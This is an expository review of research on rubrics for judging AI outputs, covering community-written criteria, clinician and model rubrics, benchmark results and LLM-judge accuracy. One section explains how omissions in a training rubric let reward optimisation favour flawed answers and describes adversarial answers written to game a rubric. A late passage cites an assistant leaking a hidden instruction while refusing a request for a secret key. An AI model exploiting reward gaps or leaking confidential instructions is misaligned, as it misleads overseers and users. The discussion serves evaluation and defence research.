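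GPT-4o had one short prompt and one attempt per object, and newer models may well have more information about braille devices. The annotators also knew which rubric was the model's and used their own as the standard. But most of the differences in the table are factual, and a blind reader or a drummer could check them, so bias toward the annotators' own rubrics probably doesn't explain them.

Johnson and colleagues scored a new set of 300 images with the community rubrics but not with GPT-4o's, so the study didn't measure how much the verdicts depend on who wrote the rubric. The two notetaker rubrics differ on screens, but we don't know how many images would pass one and fail the other.

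### Whether a judge can apply a community's rubric

The 300 images came from five image generators, with 50 images of each object. The researcher who had led the work on each object's rubric labelled that object's images by hand. GPT-4o then judged the images, and its results are averages over five runs. The table's last column shows how often a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher.

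| Object | Passed by the researcher | Passed by the judge | Agreement | Agreement if the judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The judge agreed with the researcher on 78% to 88% of images, but so few images were acceptable that it beat rejecting everything only for the guide cane. It passed too few images of the pallanguzhi, recognizing only 22% of the acceptable ones, and too many of every other object. The researcher had rejected about three-quarters of the notetaker images that the judge passed.

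Agreement was above 80% on 44% of the 48 individual criteria but below 50% on 10%. The judge did well on the colour of a cane (98%) and badly on whether braille dots form valid cells (39%) or whether the boat's stern has the right shape (43%). The braille result is a serious failure on one of the things participants cared about most, because a blind reader can't make sense of invalid braille.

The requirement to meet every criterion hid many of these mistakes. A bad picture of a drum usually has several faults, and the judge needs to catch only one to reject it. A judge like this could become less reliable as image generators improve, even if the judge and rubric stay the same, because the faults that remain may be ones it often misses. The best of the five generators, OpenAI's GPT Image-1, produced acceptable notetakers 40% of the time, and all of its failures had invalid braille. Across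 all five generators, the judge caught only 35% of the images with that fault. Most of GPT Image-1's failed drums had decorative patterns on the body, and the judge caught only 18% of the images with those.

Some criteria were nearly impossible to check from a picture. Participants said that a pallanguzhi board should be teak, and the judge agreed with the researcher on this only 56% of the time. The participants had also explained that the teak is deep brown. Rewording the criterion as "made of deep-brown wood" would keep most of what they meant and give the judge a feature it could check, though the participants should have the chance to approve the new wording.

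### What the written criterion leaves behind

The researchers' labels have their own weakness, because each came from someone who remembered the workshops. Johnson and colleagues had a second researcher, who hadn't worked directly with the participants, apply the same rubrics. This researcher agreed with the rubric's creator on 88% to 100% of the images for five of the objects, but on only 64% for the guide cane. For the cane, the judge's labels were closer to the creator's than the second researcher's were.

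The second researcher's notes and the discussions that followed worked rather like cognitive interviews. The two researchers agreed only 58% of the time on a criterion that bans "heavy embellishments" on the saree. Participants had been happy with a decorated gold border but objected to extra decoration on the body of the cloth. The rubric's creator knew this, but the second researcher took the criterion to ban all decoration. Participation had produced the right distinction, but the shortened wording left it out.

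A preference can disappear in the same way. The blind participants consistently preferred pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards, partly because this fits their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. The final criterion accepts either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one. Both exist, so the criterion is factually correct, but it leaves out a choice that only the community could make. The researchers may have judged the preference less essential than the other features. A note of what participants asked for and why each request was kept, changed or dropped, like the record of changes that the FDA recommends, would let them see what happened to their preference.

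### Five organizations and four general headings

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a benchmark that tests health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. In India, the researchers interviewed representatives of five health-focused civil-society organizations, four of which already ran chatbots. Fifteen paid data workers, five for each language, then wrote 810 questions of the kind they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.

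The questions differ from those in a medical exam. One person with diabetes doesn't feel like taking medication and asks how to control the disease without it. Another has heard that wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children. A third says the older women at home advise breastfeeding a baby immediately after birth, but the doctors at the hospital prevent it, and asks what to do.

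The organizations also described what makes a good answer. The researchers reduced this advice to four criteria, which raters mark yes, somewhat or no: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. The table matches each piece of advice to the closest criterion.

| What the organizations wanted | Closest heading |
|---|---|
| Begin by asking for missing details | None |
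| Use familiar, accessible language | Clarity and fluency |
| Inform people without overwhelming them | Completeness and conciseness |
| Reassure people without giving orders | None |
| Avoid diagnosing too soon | Accuracy, at most |
| Take account of family and social circumstances | Helpfulness and relevance, at most |

Consultation seems to have changed the questions far more than the rubric. The rubric's four headings would suit almost any chatbot in any country, and an AI developer could have written them quickly. Hamna and colleagues don't compare them with a rubric from before the interviews, so it is unclear exactly what the interviews added. Raters also had guidelines and examples for each heading, which may have preserved some of the detail.

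The rubric might even penalize a chatbot for following the organizations' advice. They wanted a chatbot to begin by finding out what the user had left out, but the helpfulness heading covers whether the answer directly addresses the question. An answer that starts with two questions could easily lose marks. The researchers had a practical reason for the omission, since they tested single replies, not conversations. Even so, a single reply can include a question, and a yes-or-no criterion could check whether it does.

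An answer to the breastfeeding question could get four good marks for being clear, accurate and complete on the medical facts, yet give the mother no help in talking to her relatives or the hospital. It would lose marks on a criterion such as "suggests how to raise the matter with the doctor". The organizations could probably write a criterion like this for each type of question in an afternoon.

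Twenty-three native speakers rated answers from three models, as did two LLM judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M. The LLM judges gave nearly everything high marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human ratings. In pairwise comparisons, people preferred the answers of the Chinese model Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's.

The study didn't test more specific criteria, so it doesn't show whether the general headings were to blame. A heading like "helpful" leaves a lot to the judge, but the judges may also have been poor at the languages. The raters' recorded spoken explanations of their choices between answers are a promising source of better criteria. The raters were given no instructions about what makes an answer good, so their explanations should show what they themselves cared about.

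### Who speaks for a group

The people consulted may not be able to speak for everyone affected. Johnson and colleagues recruited partly through mailing lists and the team's own social networks, and held all the workshops in English. They treated participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives. Hamna and colleagues consulted organizations that know many low-income and rural families, but the organizations said their views couldn't replace those of users. The 15 data workers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Older people and people who have to borrow a phone may have quite different needs.

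Money also affects who takes part. UK participants in the image study received £75, and Indian participants received a 500-rupee voucher, worth less than £5. The organizations that advised on Samiksha received nothing, and the researchers kept the interviews short because the staff had little time.

How much this matters depends on whether the author wants knowledge or preferences. Suppose nine in ten braille users know that a notetaker doesn't need a screen. Two users chosen at random would almost certainly catch GPT-4o's mistake, because the chance that neither knows is 1%. Learning a community's preferences takes many more people. If the community is evenly split, seven or more out of ten participants will favour the same side about a third of the time, and the author may mistake this for a consensus.

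Small groups within the community are easy to miss. If 5% of the people concerned are deaf-blind, a random sample of ten participants will include none of them 60% of the time. Rubric developers can reduce this risk by recruiting for the differences that are likely to matter. For the fever rubric, they would look for parents who read little English, have no car or are caring for a child alone. They also need to test the rubric again before using it elsewhere, as COSMIN advises for questionnaires. Johnson and colleagues warn that even a guide cane rubric might look different in Tanzania.

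None of this is a good reason to leave out the people affected. A rubric written by three developers also reflects the views of a small and unusual group, and usually no one asks them whom they represent.

### What to do with contested criteria

Participants in the image study disagreed with one another about 33% of the workshop images, ranging from 13% for the racing boat to 63% for the board game. The researchers left highly contested criteria out of the rubrics, including one about red tape on guide canes. They explain that this limited the rubrics to features that participants agreed were essential, but admit that it risks repeating the dominant view.

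Leaving a disputed criterion out of a rubric favors one side. Some participants objected to red tape on canes and others accepted it. With no criterion on the subject, canes with red tape pass, as the second group wanted, and a reader of the rubric can't tell that anyone objected.

Suppose 50 out of 100 pictures meet all the agreed criteria and 20 of those show red tape. The generator scores 50% if tape is acceptable and 30% if it isn't. Publishing both figures takes one extra line and shows how much the dispute affects the score. A buyer has to resolve the dispute only if it changes how the generators rank.

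Some disputes may disappear when the author asks for reasons. People might disagree about whether a cane should have red tape, which often signals that the user is deaf-blind, because they imagine different users. The criterion could then require tape only when someone asks for a deaf-blind person's cane. Discussion could settle other cases, but the author should collect individual opinions first. The Indian workshops did this by having participants rate each image before the group discussed it.

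When people still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, a vote is a poor solution if the minority bears most of the harm. For example, nine parents who own kitchen scales could outvote one who doesn't, even though only that parent would be unable to use an answer that requires scales.

### Whether lay authors can judge accuracy

A more technical objection, for which there is some evidence, is that people outside a profession can't tell whether an answer is correct. The lay users in the nutrition study wrote no criteria on diet safety, and Samiksha's raters said accuracy was hard to assess even when the researchers asked only for their general impression. They felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. Hamna and colleagues conclude that accuracy and safety need a separate rubric for experts.

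That seems right for drug doses, but "lay" is ambiguous. The blind participants had no professional credentials in image generation, but they knew the layout of a braille cell, which is about as technical as anything in the study. Whether someone counts as lay should depend on whether they know the part of the construct that a criterion covers, so parents can be amateurs on dosage but experts on their own kitchens.

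The difficult cases involve both kinds of knowledge. One Samiksha question comes from a person with dengue who has heard that papaya leaves help. The community may want an answer that takes the remedy seriously, because a dismissive one would lose the user's trust. A doctor will want the answer to be honest about the evidence and to list the signs of severe dengue. An answer can meet both demands if the community decides that it must discuss papaya leaves respectfully and the doctor decides what it says about them.

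The organizations' criteria sometimes conflict. One organization favoured reassurance even if it was slightly optimistic, such as telling users that the medicine will help while directing them to a clinic. Another wanted complete facts with references. In a safety rubric, the facts should take priority, because a reassured patient may not go to the clinic. The rubric's author can still reward stating them kindly, and should tell the first organization why its criterion changed.

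### Cheaper ways to take part

A company whose model serves the whole world could not afford to hold workshops for every community and every object. Johnson and colleagues suggest having a language model draft the rubric and asking members of the community to criticize it. A few corrections may be enough if the draft is nearly right, as it was for the saree, and the company can hold workshops if the draft is badly wrong, as it was for the notetaker.

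Showing people draft criteria would catch false criteria more reliably than missing ones. A blind reader would immediately object to the criterion about the screen, but a drummer reading six sensible criteria about a mridangam might not notice that none of them mentions the membrane. Asking the drummer to describe the instrument before showing the draft would add only a few minutes and make the omission much easier to notice.

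## How the rubric's author changes the verdicts

Adding the drummer's criterion about the membrane would make the mridangam rubric more complete, but it would change how the pictures rank only if some of them show the membrane and others don't.

Researchers can use a crossed design to measure how much a rubric's author affects the verdicts. One judge scores every output with each author's rubric, so differences in the verdicts come from either the rubric or noise in the judge. Researchers can then compare average scores, rankings and pass rates, which don't always change together.

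Suppose answer A meets all five criteria of the original fever rubric, and answer B meets all but the one for headings. A parent who lives two hours from a hospital then adds a three-point criterion for explaining what to do if no clinic is nearby. Only B explains this, so B gains three points.

| | Original rubric | With the parent's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/13 = 0.77 |
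| Answer B | 8/10 = 0.80 | 11/13 = 0.85 |

The order reverses because the new criterion is worth more than A's two-point lead. If the pass mark is 0.8, both answers pass under the original rubric, but only B passes under the longer one.

Comparing rubrics by different authors requires keeping the same judge, because changing the judge can also change the outputs' ranking. The two judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's test ranked the three research tools the same way overall, but agreed on the full order for only 15 of 65 questions (23%). Two random orders of three tools would match 17% of the time.

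Average scores also need careful interpretation, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier that saw only the rubric's text predicted the judge's decisions better than chance. An author who writes easy criteria can therefore raise every score without changing the order of the outputs.

### Clinicians and a model on 823 cases

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, studied Hyperscribe, a system that updates patients' charts from recordings of medical consultations. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases, and OpenAI's o3 model wrote a third for each case. Seven versions of Hyperscribe each produced ten notes per case, and a judge scored every note with all three rubrics.

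The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the median tau for each version.

| Version of Hyperscribe | Tau, two clinicians | Tau, clinician and model | Median score of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
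| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 84.0% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 83.9% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 83.6% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 83.3% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 94.7% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 94.8% |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 94.3% |

For the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other clearly better than with the model's. For the last three, Kendall's tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between the model's rubrics and a clinician's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians'. Ten notes make 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, a tau of 0.55 means that two rubrics put about 35 pairs in the same order. The taus for the last three versions correspond to about 32 pairs.

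A ceiling effect explains part of the change. By version 5, at least a quarter of the scores were perfect, so small differences and ties decided much of the ranking. If two clinicians' rubrics both give nearly every note full marks, their rankings may differ quite a bit even when the clinicians barely disagree about quality.

That explains why agreement between clinicians fell, but not why the model's agreement with them rose. Shah and colleagues attribute the rise partly to better model rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the notes changed between versions and its rubrics didn't. The model wrote its criteria without seeing any of Hyperscribe's notes. The clinicians had read some, and their criteria may have fitted faults in those notes that later became rarer, though nobody has tested this explanation.

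The clinicians' rubrics had also passed a test that the model's had not. Each clinician compared three to five notes, chose the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if, over three runs of the judge, the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, and the study used 1,646 of them.

This rule removes rubrics that don't express their authors' preferences, which probably raised the agreement between clinicians. A rubric that passes may still be incomplete, since one well-chosen criterion may be enough to separate two notes, and the preferences behind it may be wrong. The comparison would be fairer if o3's rubrics were put through the same test, using the clinicians' choices of best and worst notes.

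Other features made the rubrics more alike. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the chart, and the median clinician rubric had only five criteria. Clinicians could also start from a draft already filled in from the case. But o3 was instructed to assess only how faithfully a note recorded the consultation, while the clinicians also considered safety and workflow.

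Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study. The company has a practical reason to like the result, because a clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and the model's cost $0.02. Only 4.4% of the 823 cases, about 36, were of high acuity, so an average over all of them gives little information about the notes in which an omission could do the most harm.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the crossed design to 700 questions in health, finance, law and research. One judge scored the same eight models' answers with expert rubrics and with rubrics written by other models. Among the seven general-purpose models that wrote rubrics, GPT-5.2 produced the rankings closest to those from the expert rubrics, with a tau of 0.35. Its tau fell to 0.16 when the researchers kept only the three answers that the expert rubric ranked highest. Some fall is likely when weak answers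 are removed, but buyers usually choose among strong systems, where the rubric's author seems to matter most.

### Human criteria on hard pairs

Agreement with an expert's rubric doesn't show which rubric is right. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether rubrics help a judge choose the answer that people prefer. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers. Two annotators wrote criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each judge then compared the same pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human-written rubric.

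| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from replacing its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |

Model-written rubrics from five methods contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. The method that captured the most of them started from general headings that people had written. Generating more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy was 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two randomly drawn human criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

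The verdict can reverse depending on whether a human or a model wrote the rubric. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates the savings. The first wins under the human's rubric, which requires the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. Under the model's rubric, which tests for correct arithmetic, the second wins.

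The human rubric seems right to require that the answer ask for the rate, because the result depends heavily on it. If the user means a lump sum, it would grow to about 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%. But the rubric also forbids calculating from guessed figures, and many users might prefer an answer that gives an example and then asks for the rate. The models in the nutrition study also left out follow-up questions, so the omission here doesn't look like an isolated mistake.

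The gains are so large partly because Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs. They kept a pair if the request was complex, if the worse answer looked better (for instance, because it was at least 1.5 times as long), or if judges had reasoned badly about it. That is why two of the judges in the table did worse than chance without a rubric. If a fifth of the pairs in ordinary use were this hard, and the rubric's author made no difference to the rest, a gain of 26 points on the hard pairs would raise overall accuracy by only about five points.

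The average may not reflect the pairs that matter most. On the safety requests, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% of the time with human ones, using the same method. There were only about 80 such pairs, but a difference of 66 points is too large to be due to chance.

A model can close most of the gap with human-written criteria if it learns from people's choices. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred, and asked it for criteria that would tell the two apart. Their method collected these criteria in a bank, learned a weight for each, and selected six for each new request without seeing the answers. The open-weight judge GPT-OSS-120B was right on 82.8% of the RubricBench pairs with these criteria, 83.1% with human-written ones and 59.0% with its own.

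The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the method may still have learned what the dataset's annotators tend to like. It also scored lower on safety than the human rubrics (83.8% versus 92.5%). Still, the result suggests that the rubric writer's knowledge of how people tell good answers from bad ones matters more than whether the writer is a person or a model.

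### Similar criteria, different scores

*RubricRAG* shows why, if human rubrics work better, training models to write similar ones may not be enough. A small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations in several ways, and an even smaller model used them to score answers by physicians. The researchers compared these scores with those from the physicians' rubrics.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Similarity in meaning to the physicians' rubric | Rank correlation of scores | Average score |
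|---|---|---|---|
| From the conversation alone | 0.521 | 0.426 | -0.035 |
| With randomly chosen examples | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| After fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| With physicians' rubrics for similar questions | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |

Reinforcement learning rewarded the model mainly for similarity to the physicians' rubrics. Its rubrics became closer to theirs in meaning and wording than those it wrote from the conversation alone, but their scores agreed less with the physicians'. Fine-tuning brought the wording closer but moved the meaning further away. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions improved both the similarity and the agreement between scores. With 300 conversations, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

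The average scores differ much more. The same answers averaged 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics and slightly below zero under those the model wrote from the conversation alone. One of the published rubrics shows a possible reason. It is for a conversation in which a woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. Five of the model's criteria award a total of 17 points for things like recommending a transfer to a better-equipped hospital. The other five subtract a total of 17 points, but they describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency.

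A judge that takes those criteria literally would give a perfect answer 17 - 17 = 0 points. An otherwise perfect answer that downplayed the urgency would avoid a four-point penalty and score 4/17, or 0.24. The physicians' rubric correctly deducts points for failures, such as ten points if the answer doesn't tell the woman to call for help. A measure of similarity in meaning can easily miss the model's error, because the model's criterion is on the right topic and only its sign is wrong.

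### When a rubric is worse than none

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that a hastily written rubric can be worse than no rubric. They tested two judges from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and each judge wrote its own rubrics. The tests used JudgeBench, which contains pairs of answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and PPE, which contains people's preferences between chatbot answers.

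| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| After reading eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| After splitting and filtering criteria | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

In mathematics, a general criterion such as "explains each step clearly" does little to separate a right answer from a wrong one, and it can distract the judge from checking the result. For the last row, Shen and colleagues split any criterion that more than two of the sample answers met, removed duplicates, and dropped criteria that favoured a weaker model's answers over a stronger one's.

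Half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than either judge. Reading them may have given the rubric writer solutions to some of the problems as well as ideas for criteria. That could explain part of GPT-4o's gain on JudgeBench, though Llama also had sample answers and did slightly worse than with no rubric.

Rubrics written by newer models made the judge much more accurate on JudgeBench but slightly less accurate on a set of hard chat comparisons. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models write rubrics from the prompt alone and gave them all to the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini. On JudgeBench, the judge's accuracy was 61.5% with GPT-4.1's rubrics, 83.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 85.4% with GLM-5.1's. On the chat comparisons, it was 75.7%, 74.3% and 72.6%, respectively.

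The newer models probably solved the problems and put the solutions into their rubrics, so the judge only had to check whether each answer matched. Open conversation often has no solution to write down, and there the stronger models gained nothing. The 2024 result is therefore out of date for questions with a right answer, but it is still a fair warning about requests that depend on what a particular person needs.

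### Why the studies seem to disagree

Model-written rubrics look about as good as clinicians' in the clinical study, but far worse than human ones on RubricBench. Much of the difference comes from the human rubrics. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 to 0.46 means that two rankings put 71% to 73% of pairs in the same order. Rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed on only 69% to 72% of pairs for the same notes, so the model had only a low level of agreement to match. On RubricBench, judges chose correctly on 47% to 60% of pairs with their own rubrics and on 73% to 85% with the human ones.

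The two sets of percentages measure different kinds of agreement, one with a single clinician's rubric and the other with people's preferences. RubricBench's human rubrics also merged two people's work, while the clinical study used rubrics from individual clinicians. A rubric that two clinicians had agreed on might have beaten o3's.

The tasks differ as well. Most of what a medical note should contain is in the transcript, so a model can list it from there. The hardest requests in RubricBench depend on something unstated, such as the task being impossible or a fact being missing. The fever rubric needs both kinds of criterion. A current model could probably write the dosing criterion from published guidance, but it would have less information to work from when writing the one for a family without scales.

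### When the rubric is a training reward

An omission from a rubric does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because training moves the model's outputs towards whatever scores well. Yang and colleagues give the example of a rubric for a question about the capital of France that checks only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia earns full marks, so training does not discourage the error.

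An omission does most harm when leaving something out helps an answer earn points elsewhere. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training reaches the optimum under that penalty, the odds of one kind of answer over another become

$$\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \, e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Here *p* is the share of A-type answers before training and *p′* is their share after. The rewards are *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>*, and *β* is the penalty strength.

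Suppose *β* is 0.05 and 5% of a model's fever answers resemble A, with headings but no advice for families far from a clinic, while the other 95% resemble B, with the advice but no headings. Under the original rubric, A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, which multiplies the odds of an A-type answer by about 55 and raises the share of such answers from 5% to 74%. With the parent's criterion added, A's reward is 0.077 lower than B's, and the share falls to about 1%. Omitting that criterion would have put two answers in the wrong order in a benchmark, but in training it removes the advice from most of the answers that used to include it.

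Yang and colleagues try to find such gaps before training starts. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms the defect. The model that wrote the rubric then revises the criteria so that the answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

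Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the rubrics that the same model wrote directly. On JudgeBench the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so better criteria must account for most of the gain. When the attacker described a possible defect without writing out the bad answer, accuracy reached only 71.7%, perhaps because some of the imagined defects weren't real.

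The researchers then trained three small Qwen models with rubrics from five methods. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. For the smallest model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with direct rubrics and to 24.3% with repaired ones. The difference was much smaller for the strongest model, whose win rate rose from 40.0% to 41.7% with direct rubrics and to 42.4% with repaired ones.

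A model also judged these results, and the study had no expert-written rubrics for comparison. The attacker can expose only defects that it can generate and the other models can detect. If no model's output mentions that a family may live far from a clinic, the rubric will still omit this problem after all seven rounds.

Such gaps still appear to be common with recent models. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions and then edited its answers to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. When Opus 5 wrote the rubrics, the edited answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had missed. Rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced no reliable gain.

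Editing the answers to fail the model-written criteria had a far larger effect. The edited answers failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. This drop is unsurprising, since an answer that fails every criterion in any sensible rubric is likely to be bad by most standards. It still suggests that a developer can use a model-written rubric to notice when a product has become much worse, though using it to improve a good product is riskier.

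Editing answers to meet all of the physicians' criteria also did little to raise their scores on the model-written criteria. Each set therefore included requirements that the other lacked, and the experiment doesn't show which of those requirements patients would care about.

### The comparison nobody has made

All of these studies compare people's rubrics with models' rubrics, or rubrics from different models. None of them applies separate rubrics from experts, developers and affected groups to the same outputs. These groups tend to leave out different things, but nobody knows how often the omissions change a verdict.

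For the fever example, the study might take 200 real questions from parents and eight chatbots' answers to them. Several paediatricians, several developers and several parents would each write a rubric alone, with the same instructions, time and access to sample answers. One judge would apply every rubric, and a second judge would repeat the scoring to check that the result didn't depend on the choice of judge.

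Each group needs several authors because individuals differ too. If two paediatricians' rankings agree at a tau of 0.41, and a paediatrician's and a parent's agree at 0.40, the choice of group makes little difference to the ranking, even if their rubrics differ in content. If the second figure is 0.20, the choice of group matters a lot. Each author could set their own points first and then use the shares in a common blueprint, which would separate disagreements about content from disagreements about weight.

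The answers also have to differ where the groups disagree. If none of the eight chatbots' answers address families far from a clinic, the parents' criterion won't change the ranking, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the parents had added nothing. The researchers could prevent this by adding edited pairs of answers that are identical except that one tells the family what to do when no clinic is near.

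## Wrong verdicts that content checks do not catch

Adding the parents' criterion about distant clinics would fill a gap in the fever rubric, but the judge would still have to understand it and find the evidence in each answer. On RubricBench, judges with human-written rubrics chose the wrong answer in 15% to 27% of pairs. Some of those rubrics may have had gaps too, but reading the criteria can't show how many of the mistakes came from the judges.

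### An old objection to content validity

The psychologist Robert Guion subtitled his 1977 article on content validity "The source of my discontent". He and other critics, including Messick, objected that validity concerns what scores mean, but experts who review a test's content haven't looked at any scores. For example, every question on a maths test may cover course material, but slow readers may do badly because they run out of time. Only a study of the students' responses would reveal this.

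Fitzpatrick concluded that test specialists should drop the term "content validity". Experts who compare questions with a definition are judging "content representativeness" or "content relevance". These judgments are useful but don't establish what a score means. Researchers who also study people's responses are already investigating construct validity, so they don't need another name for it.

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond accept the logic of this objection but keep the term, because teachers and test developers understand it. They see the dispute as mostly about names. They think any good case for using a test of knowledge or skill needs evidence about its content. Few people on either side think such evidence is enough by itself.

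The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of three US professional bodies, took a similar position. It replaced the term "content validity" with "validity evidence based on test content" and listed this as one of five sources of evidence, all of which apply to the fever rubric.

| Source of evidence | What it would show for the fever rubric |
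|---|---|
| Test content | The criteria cover the blueprint in proportion |
| Response processes | The judge decides each criterion from the relevant part of the answer |
| Internal structure | Scores on the criteria are related in the way the blueprint implies |
| Relations to other variables | Scores agree with paediatricians' own ratings, or with how the children fared |
| Consequences | Choosing or training a chatbot by its score leads to safer advice |

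Guion argued in 1978 that an employment test has content validity only if its tasks resemble the work and its scoring resembles the way people evaluate the job. By that standard, a panel's approval of a rubric is not enough, because the panel has not checked how the LLM judge scores with it. This gap matters more for LLM judges than for multiple-choice exams, where marking is mechanical.

### How often judges misapply a criterion

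*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on criteria that people had already written and checked. Each of the 2,458 items in its benchmark, RuVerBench, has one AI output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets the criterion. The outputs are 1,615 research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (pieces of words), and 843 records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

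The table gives results for five of the 18 judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
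| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human labellers, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges made about as many mistakes as the people did, and newer models may make fewer. But small error rates add up over a long rubric. If errors are independent, a judge that is right on 94.7% of criteria gets all 20 criteria in a rubric right for only 34% of outputs, and one that is right on 89.4% does so for only 11%.

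False alarms also make up a larger share of a judge's flags when a fault is rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 fever answers omit the urgent signs, and the judge is right 94.7% of the time whether or not the signs are there. It will flag about 19 of the 20, but it will also flag about 52 of the other 980. Nearly three-quarters of the answers it flags will include the urgent signs.

Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and sometimes it added a requirement the criterion didn't contain. For the fever rubric, a judge might give full credit to an answer that lists only one urgent sign, or reject a correct list because it doesn't use the word "urgent".

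A judge can also answer a different question from the one in the criterion. In one example, a user asks a coding assistant for a secret key. The assistant refuses, but its refusal reveals a hidden instruction. The criterion is whether the assistant kept its instructions private, yet the judge passes the response because refusing was right.

LLM judges make more mistakes on some criteria than on others. When judging research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format but only 86.4% on logic. A rubric that gives both the same number of points will therefore measure format more accurately, even if its author cares more about logic.

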